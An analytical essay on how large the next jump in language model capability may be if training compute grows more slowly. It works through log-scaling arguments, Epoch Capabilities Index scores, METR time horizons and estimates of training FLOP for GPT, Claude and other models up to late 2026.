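# How large the next jump in language model capability will be if training compute grows more slowly

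## The argument that slower compute growth means smaller gains

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a developer sets by running the program over a huge body of text and adjusting them after each prediction. Companies release these models in generations. In the best-known series, OpenAI's GPT, GPT-2 appeared in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020, GPT-4 in 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 in September 2026. Each generation up to GPT-4 was clearly more capable than the one before and took roughly a hundred times as much computation to train. Forecasters have asked whether the gains must shrink if training computation stops growing at that pace.

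### Training and its cost

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Developers track its progress by the pretraining loss, the average error of its predictions on text it has not seen. Some use perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a random choice among eight equally likely fragments of text. The second stage is post-training. Its most important part is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results.

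According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models received about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training until September 2024. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Such models also use more inference compute, the compute a trained model uses while working on a task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* described pretraining and reasoning as complementary approaches to scaling.

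"Training compute" here means the number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on two numbers, in a model's final training run. For pretraining, this is approximately six times the number of parameters active at each step times the number of text fragments (tokens) in the training data. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow applied this rule to unofficial reports that GPT-4 had 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, which gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A separate calculation based on the hardware, with 25,000 chips running for three months at a third of their peak speed, gives the same figure. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

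Training compute grew by a little under two orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In a talk on training GPT-4.5, which Lockwood partly transcribed, OpenAI staff described a convention of treating "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". GPT-4.5 fits this convention as a half step. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, put its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, which is one order of magnitude, half of the two in a full step.

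GPT-5 did not follow the trend in training compute set by earlier GPT models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that staying on trend would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, a million times as much as GPT-2, but OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5. The version number alone therefore no longer shows how much compute a model used, although Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was trained in OpenAI's largest run so far, on more than 100,000 chips.

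The final training run is only part of a developer's R&D compute, which covers all experiments and training runs and excludes only the compute that serves users. The two can move in opposite directions in size. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run that year was smaller than its predecessor's.

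### Why compute looked like the main driver

Pretraining loss falls so regularly as compute rises that developers can forecast a large model's loss from small models. In the GPT-4.5 talk, OpenAI's staff named this predictability as one of two defining features of the GPT approach. The other was that lower loss kept leading to greater intelligence, in a way they called mysterious. This second link is weaker, because nobody has a formula for how much a given drop in loss improves a model's ability to write software or diagnose an illness.

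Researchers have therefore looked for a relation between compute and capability itself, which requires a measure of capability that works across years. Individual tests, or benchmarks, don't stay useful for long enough because models soon score close to the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a single score for each of 179 models from their results on 38 benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The evaluation organisation METR instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%.

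Comparing old and new models on either scale would overstate the effect of compute, because training methods improved over the same years. To separate the two effects, Ho and colleagues compared small and large models from the same family, trained with the same methods. Across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, capability rose by about 0.39 units for each tenfold increase in training compute, on a scale that puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) covers a similar comparison for time horizons, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. On a plot with logarithmic axes, a common slope fitted the models reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the trend levelled off somewhat at the top.

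Both results describe a logarithmic relation, in which equal steps in capability require multiplying compute by the same factor. Each extra FLOP has therefore added less capability than the one before. Progress looked steady because compute grew exponentially. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and describes AI progress as "dominated by scale".

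### The argument step by step

In this argument, algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that give the same capability for less training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. By one simple measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency, so if a new method halves the compute a task requires, a training run of the same size provides twice as much effective compute.

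With that in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. Capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute.
2. Each past GPT generation came with about 100 times the training compute of the one before.
3. Training compute cannot go on growing that fast, because chips, power and money run short.
4. The next jump in capability should therefore be smaller than the earlier ones.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a version of the third step. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute therefore adds roughly a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the model. Investors who want to see returns before paying for the next tenfold increase have to wait longer each time. Since compute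 correlates strongly with capability, Epoch AI expected AI progress to slow as well.

The first step concerns effective compute, but the second and third concern only training compute. The conclusion in the fourth step therefore follows only if better methods will not make up for the slower growth in training compute, an assumption that usually goes unstated.

### The formula and a small example

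The argument fits in one line:

gain = s × (Δlog C + Δlog A)

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Δlog is the change in the logarithm between two models, so with base-10 logarithms Δlog C is the number of orders of magnitude by which training compute grew, and Δlog A is the same for efficiency. Their sum is the growth in effective compute. The slope s is the capability gained per order of magnitude of effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues derive an equation of this form for time horizons, where capability is the logarithm of the time horizon. They estimate a slope of about 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8, whatever its starting length.

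On an imaginary index, s is 10 points. In the past, a new generation arrived every two years with 100 times the compute of the last, so Δlog C was 2. For the next one, Δlog C halves to 1, which means only 10 times the compute. This is a much larger cut than halving the next model's compute, which would give a multiple of 50 and a Δlog C of 1.7.

| Case | Δlog C | Δlog A | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
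| Past generation, methods frozen | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Next generation, methods frozen | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Past generation, efficiency up tenfold | 2 | 1 | 30 |
| Next generation, efficiency again up tenfold | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Next generation, efficiency growth halves too | 1 | 0.5 | 15 |

If A is fixed, halving Δlog C halves the gain. If A keeps growing at its old rate, the gain falls by only a third. The last row matters because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so halving the growth of R&D compute halves the growth of the time horizon. When they added human researchers as an input and let their number keep growing, the fall was about 45%. They acknowledge that their main model rules out a future in which AI systems speed up research without more hardware.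 The effect of a compute slowdown therefore depends heavily on whether chips or research labour limit the search for better methods.

### Four ways the argument can fail

Compute growth may not slow, or may not slow yet. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* judged that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, a step beyond the models of its time comparable to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That estimate concerns what is technically possible, while the analysis of lead times concerns what investors will pay for, so the two conflict less directly than they seem to. Even if a company's stock of chips grows more slowly, it can enlarge its final training runs for a while by giving them a larger share of those chips.

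The slope s may also change. It could fall if pretraining runs short of good text, or rise if a new kind of training makes better use of each FLOP. Current estimates are too imprecise to rule out either. Using the three LLaMA families, Ho and colleagues estimated slopes from about 0.28 to 0.46 units per order of magnitude. The choice of slope also affects the estimate of A, because if compute contributed less to past progress, better methods must have contributed more. The lowest slope implies that the compute needed for a given capability fell 20-fold a year, while the highest implies only a 4-fold fall. A low s would therefore mean that a slowdown in compute reduces future gains less.

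GPT-5 illustrates a faster rise in A. Epoch AI estimated, from limited data, that new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold for the same performance. That is an order of magnitude in Δlog A, and it explains how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks even though Δlog C between them was probably negative. This accounting is slightly imprecise because the formula has no term for inference compute, so any gain from thinking longer is counted in A or s.

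The value of A also depends on scale, which a single number hides. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of an innovation that cuts the compute needed by a factor of two for a tiny model and a factor of ten for a gigantic one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) likewise treats the efficiency gain as a function of the compute in use. To the extent that methods work this way, slower growth in C also slows growth in A, which supports the original argument.

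Finally, a model may improve without its benchmark score rising much. Scores run from 0 to 100%, and Ho and colleagues model them as an S-shaped function of capability, which is nearly flat when the test is too hard for a model, steep in the middle, and flat again when the test is too easy. Equal improvements in capability can therefore change the score by very different amounts. Comparing log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p) for a score p, corrects for this because log-odds rise linearly with capability in their model. An increase of 1 in natural log-odds raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%. Someone who saw only the second change could easily conclude that progress had stalled. Conversely, a model that reaches the steep part of a new benchmark's curve will appear to leap ahead even if capability is growing more slowly than before.

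### Jump per release and gain per year

"The next jump will be smaller" can mean that the next release improves less on its predecessor or that capability rises less each year, and one can happen without the other. In the imaginary index, a generation took two years and brought 30 points with improving methods, or 15 a year. Suppose compute growth then halves while efficiency keeps improving at the same rate. A company that still releases every two years gains 20 points each time. If it waits for the traditional 100-fold increase in compute, the next release takes four years, and by then efficiency has also risen 100-fold. That release gains 40 points, more than any before it, although yearly progress has dropped from 15 points to 10.

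If a company releases an update every few months, each update will show a small gain even when yearly progress is fast. A disappointing release is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown without knowing how long it came after the previous release.

Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) projected that compute growth would slow by around 2029 and that AI progress would slow after a further lag of perhaps two or three years. If so, the slowdown would have little effect on a model released in 2027 or 2028, and the argument would apply to later generations.

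## How large past jumps were

Testing whether jumps have been shrinking requires comparing gains by different models, made years apart, on different tests and from different starting points. Percentage points on a benchmark are a poor unit for this. A model that moves from 50% to 60% has removed a fifth of its errors, while one that moves from 89% to 99% has removed about nine tenths of them. A rise from 1% to 3% looks negligible, but the model now solves three times as many problems.

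### Log-odds

Log-odds correct for this:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p/(1−p) is the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. A rise from 50% to 75% triples the odds from 1 to 3 and raises the log-odds from 0 to ln 3, or about 1.10. Tripling the odds at 90% raises them from 9 to 27, which is a score of 27/28, or about 96.4%. A gain of 25 percentage points in the middle of the range is therefore the same size in log-odds as a gain of 6.4 points near the top. Near the bottom, the same gain in log-odds raises a score of 1% to only 2.9%.

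The formula assumes that scores can range from 0 to 100%, which is often untrue. Guessing alone earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and errors in the answer key keep even a perfect model below 100%. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing the result by the range between the guessing rate and the highest reachable score. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a rise from 90% to 93% is a gain of 0.39 in raw log-odds but 0.95 after the correction. Log-odds also become noisier toward the ends of the range. On a test of 100 questions, one more right answer adds 0.04 to the log-odds at 50% and 0.30 at 96%.

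### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Log-odds make gains comparable within one benchmark. Comparing gains on different benchmarks is harder, because the same improvement in a model can raise one test's score much faster than another's. The ECI therefore includes an estimate of how each benchmark responds. The method of Ho and colleagues rests on one equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Because σ reverses the log-odds formula, the equation can also be written as log-odds = α × (C − D). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each further unit of capability adds α to the log-odds, so the same gain in capability raises the log-odds twice as much on a benchmark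 with a slope of 2 as on one with a slope of 1.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and a new model scores 50% on the hard one, but neither was tested on the other benchmark. A third model scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 5% on the hard one. Its log-odds are 2.94 and −2.94, so its capability is 2.94 units above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 2.94 units below that of the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore about 5.9 units more difficult. Since a model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, the new model is also about 5.9 units more capable than the old one.

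Ho and colleagues did this for all their models at once, searching for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched 1,324 observed scores. They did not use release dates or training compute in the fit, so the method did not assume the steady rise in capability that they found.

The equation doesn't fix the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in training compute corresponded to 0.39 units on their original scale. The two anchor models are 0.84 units apart on that scale, so 0.39 units is about 9 ECI points.

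Epoch AI requires results from at least four benchmarks for each model and publishes a 90% interval with the score. GPT-4's interval is 120.8 to 130.1, and GPT-5.5 Pro's is 159.0 to 164.9. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced the Bayesian model that the index adopted in November 2026 to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. The Bayesian model also gives the probability that one language model is better than another. For example, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had both scored 169 in October, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the probability that Astra is more capable at 72%.

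### Weak points of the index

A single score can't show how a model's ability differs between subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167 in the latter. Ho and colleagues thought their own selection of benchmarks leaned toward mathematics and reasoning. Developers can also train for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks cover, raising scores without improving other abilities equally. Nor does a high score guarantee that a model can do useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for an employee.

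Scores can also change after publication, because every new result affects the fit for all models. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, but by late October *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed it at 169. Scores at the top of the scale are especially uncertain because few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues suspected that their fit exaggerated the difficulty of such tests. The calculation also has to replace any score of 100%, which has infinite log-odds, with a slightly lower value. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticised the new version for depending on which value is used.

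These errors could account for a two-point gap between two models, but a twenty-point gap is far larger than any of them.

### Jumps since GPT-3.5

The table below combines three sets of scores. The scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the first row come from an older Epoch AI dataset that goes back to 2021. The scores for GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro in the later rows come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, and those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 come from Bogaart and colleagues. The yearly rate is the gain divided by the time between the two releases.

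| Jump | ECI scores | Release dates | Days | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 118.6 → 125.8 | 15 Mar 2022, 14 Mar 2023 | 364 | 7.2 | 7 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 126.2 → 137.6 | 14 Mar 2023, 27 Feb 2025 | 716 | 11.4 | 6 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 126.2 → 150 | 14 Mar 2023, 7 Aug 2025 | 877 | 23.8 | 10 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | 150 → 161.7 | 7 Aug 2025, 23 Apr 2026 | 259 | 11.7 | 17 |
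| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 150 → 169 | 7 Aug 2025, 3 Sep 2026 | 392 | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2 | 169 → 174 | 3 Sep 2026, 9 Nov 2026 | 67 | 5 | 27 |

The gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is the least certain, because GPT-3.5's interval runs from 104 to 122 and overlaps with GPT-4's. The true gain could be anything from nothing to more than 20 points. The last row covers such a short time that an error of one point would change the yearly rate by more than five. The jump to GPT-5.5 Pro is partly due to the choice of version, since OpenAI's Pro models use more inference compute on each task. Using the standard GPT-5.5, which scored 158.7, would reduce the gain over GPT-5 to 8.7 points and the yearly rate to 12.

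These jumps did not closely follow training compute. GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and gained 11.4 points. GPT-5, which OpenAI very likely trained on less compute than GPT-4.5, scored another 12.4 points higher 161 days later. That comparison somewhat overstates GPT-5's improvement, because GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-pro had already reached 147.5 in June 2025.

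METR's time horizons cover GPT-3, which the ECI does not, and the older Epoch AI dataset lists them beside estimates of training compute. GPT-3 had a time horizon of about 9 seconds, GPT-4 of 5.4 minutes, and GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon grew about 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 26-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second jump also took less time, so the average doubling time was nearly the same, at 198 days and then 187. Training compute, however, grew about 68-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and only about threefold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The estimate for GPT-5 is rough, and the true increase could be anywhere from zero to about tenfold. Measured in orders of magnitude, even a tenfold increase would be little more than half the earlier growth.

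This seriously weakens the simple argument that less compute growth means a smaller jump. But reasoning models arrived between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and may have been a one-time gain, so it doesn't show that compute stopped mattering.

### Why frequent releases make jumps look small

The ECI rose by 24 points in the 877 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and by 19 points in the 392 days from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The second jump was about a fifth smaller but took less than half as long, so the rate of progress rose from about 10 points a year to 18.

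The effect is stronger for small updates. After GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores differed from those of the model before by −0.4, 3.7, 3.2, 2.2 and 2.4 points. Most of these changes are hard to distinguish from measurement error, but they add up to 11 points in 336 days. GPT-4.5 gained about as much over GPT-4 in more than twice the time.

Competition between developers also makes each new record a smaller improvement than it would be if one company released a model every two years. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's reasoning model o1, lasted a little over three months. In the ten months after GPT-5's release, a new model broke the record every 44 days on average, with an average gain of about 1.8 points.

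In *GPT-5*, Wildeford called the model an incremental step when it came out in August 2025, but also found it exactly on trend. Wildeford had forecast a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, not far from the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR measured. OpenAI had released much of the improvement earlier, in o1 and o3. Given GPT-5's reception, Wildeford thought it would have made more sense to give the name to o1, which seemed closer to a real change of paradigm. The official jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would then have been 16 points instead of 24, with the same underlying progress.

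### Tests for acceleration

A rate calculated from two models depends heavily on which two are chosen, so researchers at Epoch AI have fitted trends to all the models that had the top score when they were released.

In an analysis of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where they met. The best fit put the break on 8 April 2024. The top score rose by about 8 points a year before that date (90% interval 6 to 11) and about 15 points a year after it (13 to 18). To test how much the result depended on particular models, the researchers drew 2,000 random resamples of the data. The two lines did better than a single line in 80% to 90% of them, depending on how heavily the criterion penalised the extra complexity.

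Ho and colleagues had found a break in the same month, with a 1.95-fold increase in the rate of progress. They also tested their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A single detected break is therefore only moderate evidence that progress sped up.

The estimated date of the break also seems slightly early. OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, five months after that date and a few weeks after the end of its 90% interval. This may be because the two lines are required to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper trend, a continuous line can follow the jump only by steepening too early.

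*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, avoids this problem by also allowing separate lines for reasoning models and other models. It compares eight curves on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, checked its predictions for the following six months, and repeated this with later dates. On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

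More frequent releases could have created a false acceleration by adding data points to the recent period. To check this, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with daily values, drawing a straight line from each record to the next so that every day counted equally. It also ran the analysis on only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions held in both cases.

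WeirdML V2 scores were best fitted by a single straight line, which shows no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the analysis could easily have missed a real acceleration. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically and developers have focused much of their training. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may have sped up less, or not at all.

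The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, is that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6. When the first reasoning models appeared, their trend line was already almost 5 points above the older one, equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. The difference between the two rates probably overstates the change. The line for non-reasoning models starts with GPT-4, which was about 3 points above it, and an unusually high first point makes a fitted line flatter. The earlier analysis included models from before GPT-4 and put the older rate at 8, so "roughly twice as fast" is a safer summary. The change in the trend coincided with more reinforcement learning and more inference compute, and these fits cannot separate the two.

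### The frontier after April 2026

The top score barely moved for several months after GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 on 23 April 2026. Claude Fable 5 raised it to 162.5 on 9 June, and no other model in Epoch AI's data up to 13 August did better. By then the trend for reasoning models had reached 164.5, so the top score was 2 points behind. This gap was within normal variation, since the 90% prediction interval for a new record model at that date ran from 161.2 to 169.9.

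GPT-6 Astra ended the pause on 3 September. Its early score of 166 was slightly above the trend line and 4 points above the 162 that Lee gave for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave both models 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, which uses a different set of benchmarks. Astra used fewer tokens to get the same result, an improvement that a capability score doesn't measure.

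Claude Fable 5.2 then set the current record of 174 on 9 November, when the trend value was about 168. Bogaart and colleagues called this "just one data point". GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November and, according to Hong, joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the ECI. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra on the separate Intelligence Index.

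Some of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend may come from changes in scoring. The published scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both rose by 2 or 3 points during the autumn, although the models had not changed. If Fable 5.2's score includes the same shift, it would be about 171 or 172 on the earlier scale. The frontier would then have risen by 17 to 19 points a year between GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5.2, compared with 22 without the adjustment. Both rates are above the previous trend of 14 points a year, even with the flat summer included.

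## Whether training compute growth is slowing

The argument for smaller jumps assumes that growth in training compute has slowed. Whether it has depends on which compute one measures. The compute used in the largest known training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The compute used to train the most capable models has grown much more slowly, while the leading developers' total stock of chips has grown almost as fast as the largest runs.

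### Three different growth rates

Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth a year is a trend through the five largest training runs at each date. At that rate, training compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. The recent part of the trend is the least certain because data on the leading companies' own models are scarce after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

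According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the 30 months after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of at most 1.55 times a year, whereas growth of five times a year would have raised compute 56-fold over the same period. The model with the most training compute is often not the best one. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform its competitors.

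R&D compute is harder to observe. OpenAI has published the power capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. From this and a likely mix of chips, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 400,000 and then 1.7 million, or about fourfold a year. But that capacity includes the chips that serve users. OpenAI's estimated spending on R&D compute rose only 1.8-fold between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grows 1.49-fold a year. If that applied to OpenAI's spending, its R&D compute grew about 2.7-fold.

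| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known runs | 5× | since 2020 | few data on closed models after early 2025 |
| Runs behind most leading models | at most about 1.6× | 2023–2025 | companies rarely publish figures |
| OpenAI's total compute | about 4× | 2023–2025 | includes serving users |
| OpenAI's R&D compute | about 2.7× | 2024–2025 | rests on projected spending |

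Figures for other developers are even rougher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between DeepMind and other uses. Spending is easier to track. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

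### Estimates for individual models

The clearest evidence that the training runs behind leading models have stayed small came in December 2026 from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He wrote that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, and that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far less, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). He later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). GPT-4 had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model below 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026 again implies that training compute grew by a factor of at most 1.55 a year.

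McCandlish's statement covers some models that advanced the frontier, but not necessarily the strongest. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about compute scaling on the forum LessWrong, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, may have used more compute. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic also had a political reason to publish the figure. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for regulating frontier models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has called for lowering it to 10²⁵.

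Anthropic could have trained larger models. It probably had the equivalent of a million or more H100s at the end of 2025. At 30% of peak speed, a million H100s perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) contains Anthropic's pretraining losses and was published at almost the same time as McCandlish's statement. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes the gains mainly to better algorithms and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

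Outside estimates made before McCandlish's statement were often much higher than it implied. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is at least three times too high if they are among the models McCandlish meant. Training compute is hard to estimate partly because developers can train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the FLOP count for the same chips and training time can differ by a factor of two.

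A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outsider's estimate of training compute based on electrical power. A company that devoted 300 megawatts to one run could power about 200,000 H100s, which together perform up to 4 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. Running them for three months at 40% of that speed would give 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The commenter therefore considered about 10²⁷ FLOP reasonable for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. This estimates the compute available to the companies, and the amount they used may be very different.

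By the same method, training xAI's Grok 3 would have taken roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimate for GPT-4.5. This assumes that the cluster xAI built for it, with more than 100,000 H100s, ran for three months at 30% of peak 16-bit speed. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train, slightly more than it expects for GPT-4.5, so a few times 10²⁶ FLOP is plausible. Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars and did not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* puts Grok 5 at about 6 trillion total parameters, but a FLOP estimate would require the number of active parameters and training tokens.

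Even a developer with complete records might be unsure how to count a model's training compute. A company can use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's total should include the larger model's training run. Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 learned partly from the pretrained version of Mythos 5. In such cases, a low FLOP count for the smaller model leaves out some of the compute it depended on.

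### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

By 2025, post-training had become a better use of compute than pretraining. That alone doesn't explain why OpenAI chose a smaller training run, because it could have applied the new post-training techniques to GPT-4.5 or another model of that size.

Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI lacked the time and experimental compute to scale up post-training on a larger model. In reinforcement learning, a model must work through many practice tasks, and each attempt takes more compute with a larger model. Researchers also have to test the method on the new model and design enough good tasks. OpenAI was under pressure to release GPT-5, because Anthropic's models had been ahead in coding and many people had expected it as early as November 2023. OpenAI therefore took a smaller model and post-trained it as far as it could before August 2025. A smaller model is also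 cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a small one.

If this explanation is right, the drop in training compute was temporary. Post-training initially used about a hundredth as much compute as pretraining, and by one estimate developers could increase that tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would use as much compute as pretraining after eight months, and any further expansion would greatly increase the total cost of training. In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that such growth could not last much more than a year. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and that training compute would probably return to its earlier trend, though perhaps not for long.

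### Whether GPT-6 fulfilled the prediction

GPT-6 Astra appeared a year later. OpenAI hasn't published its training compute, but Axios reported that it came from OpenAI's largest run, on more than 100,000 chips. If "largest" refers to compute, the run exceeded GPT-4.5's roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The number of chips makes this likely, since 100,000 H100s at 30% of peak 16-bit speed would pass GPT-4.5's total in 77 days, and newer chips would do it sooner. Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 was therefore very probably right.

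It is less clear whether OpenAI has returned to the old trend. Fivefold yearly growth from GPT-4.5 would have required about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. A run of that size would have taken about six months on 100,000 chips, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and using 8-bit arithmetic. That is possible, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the run took or which type of chip it used.

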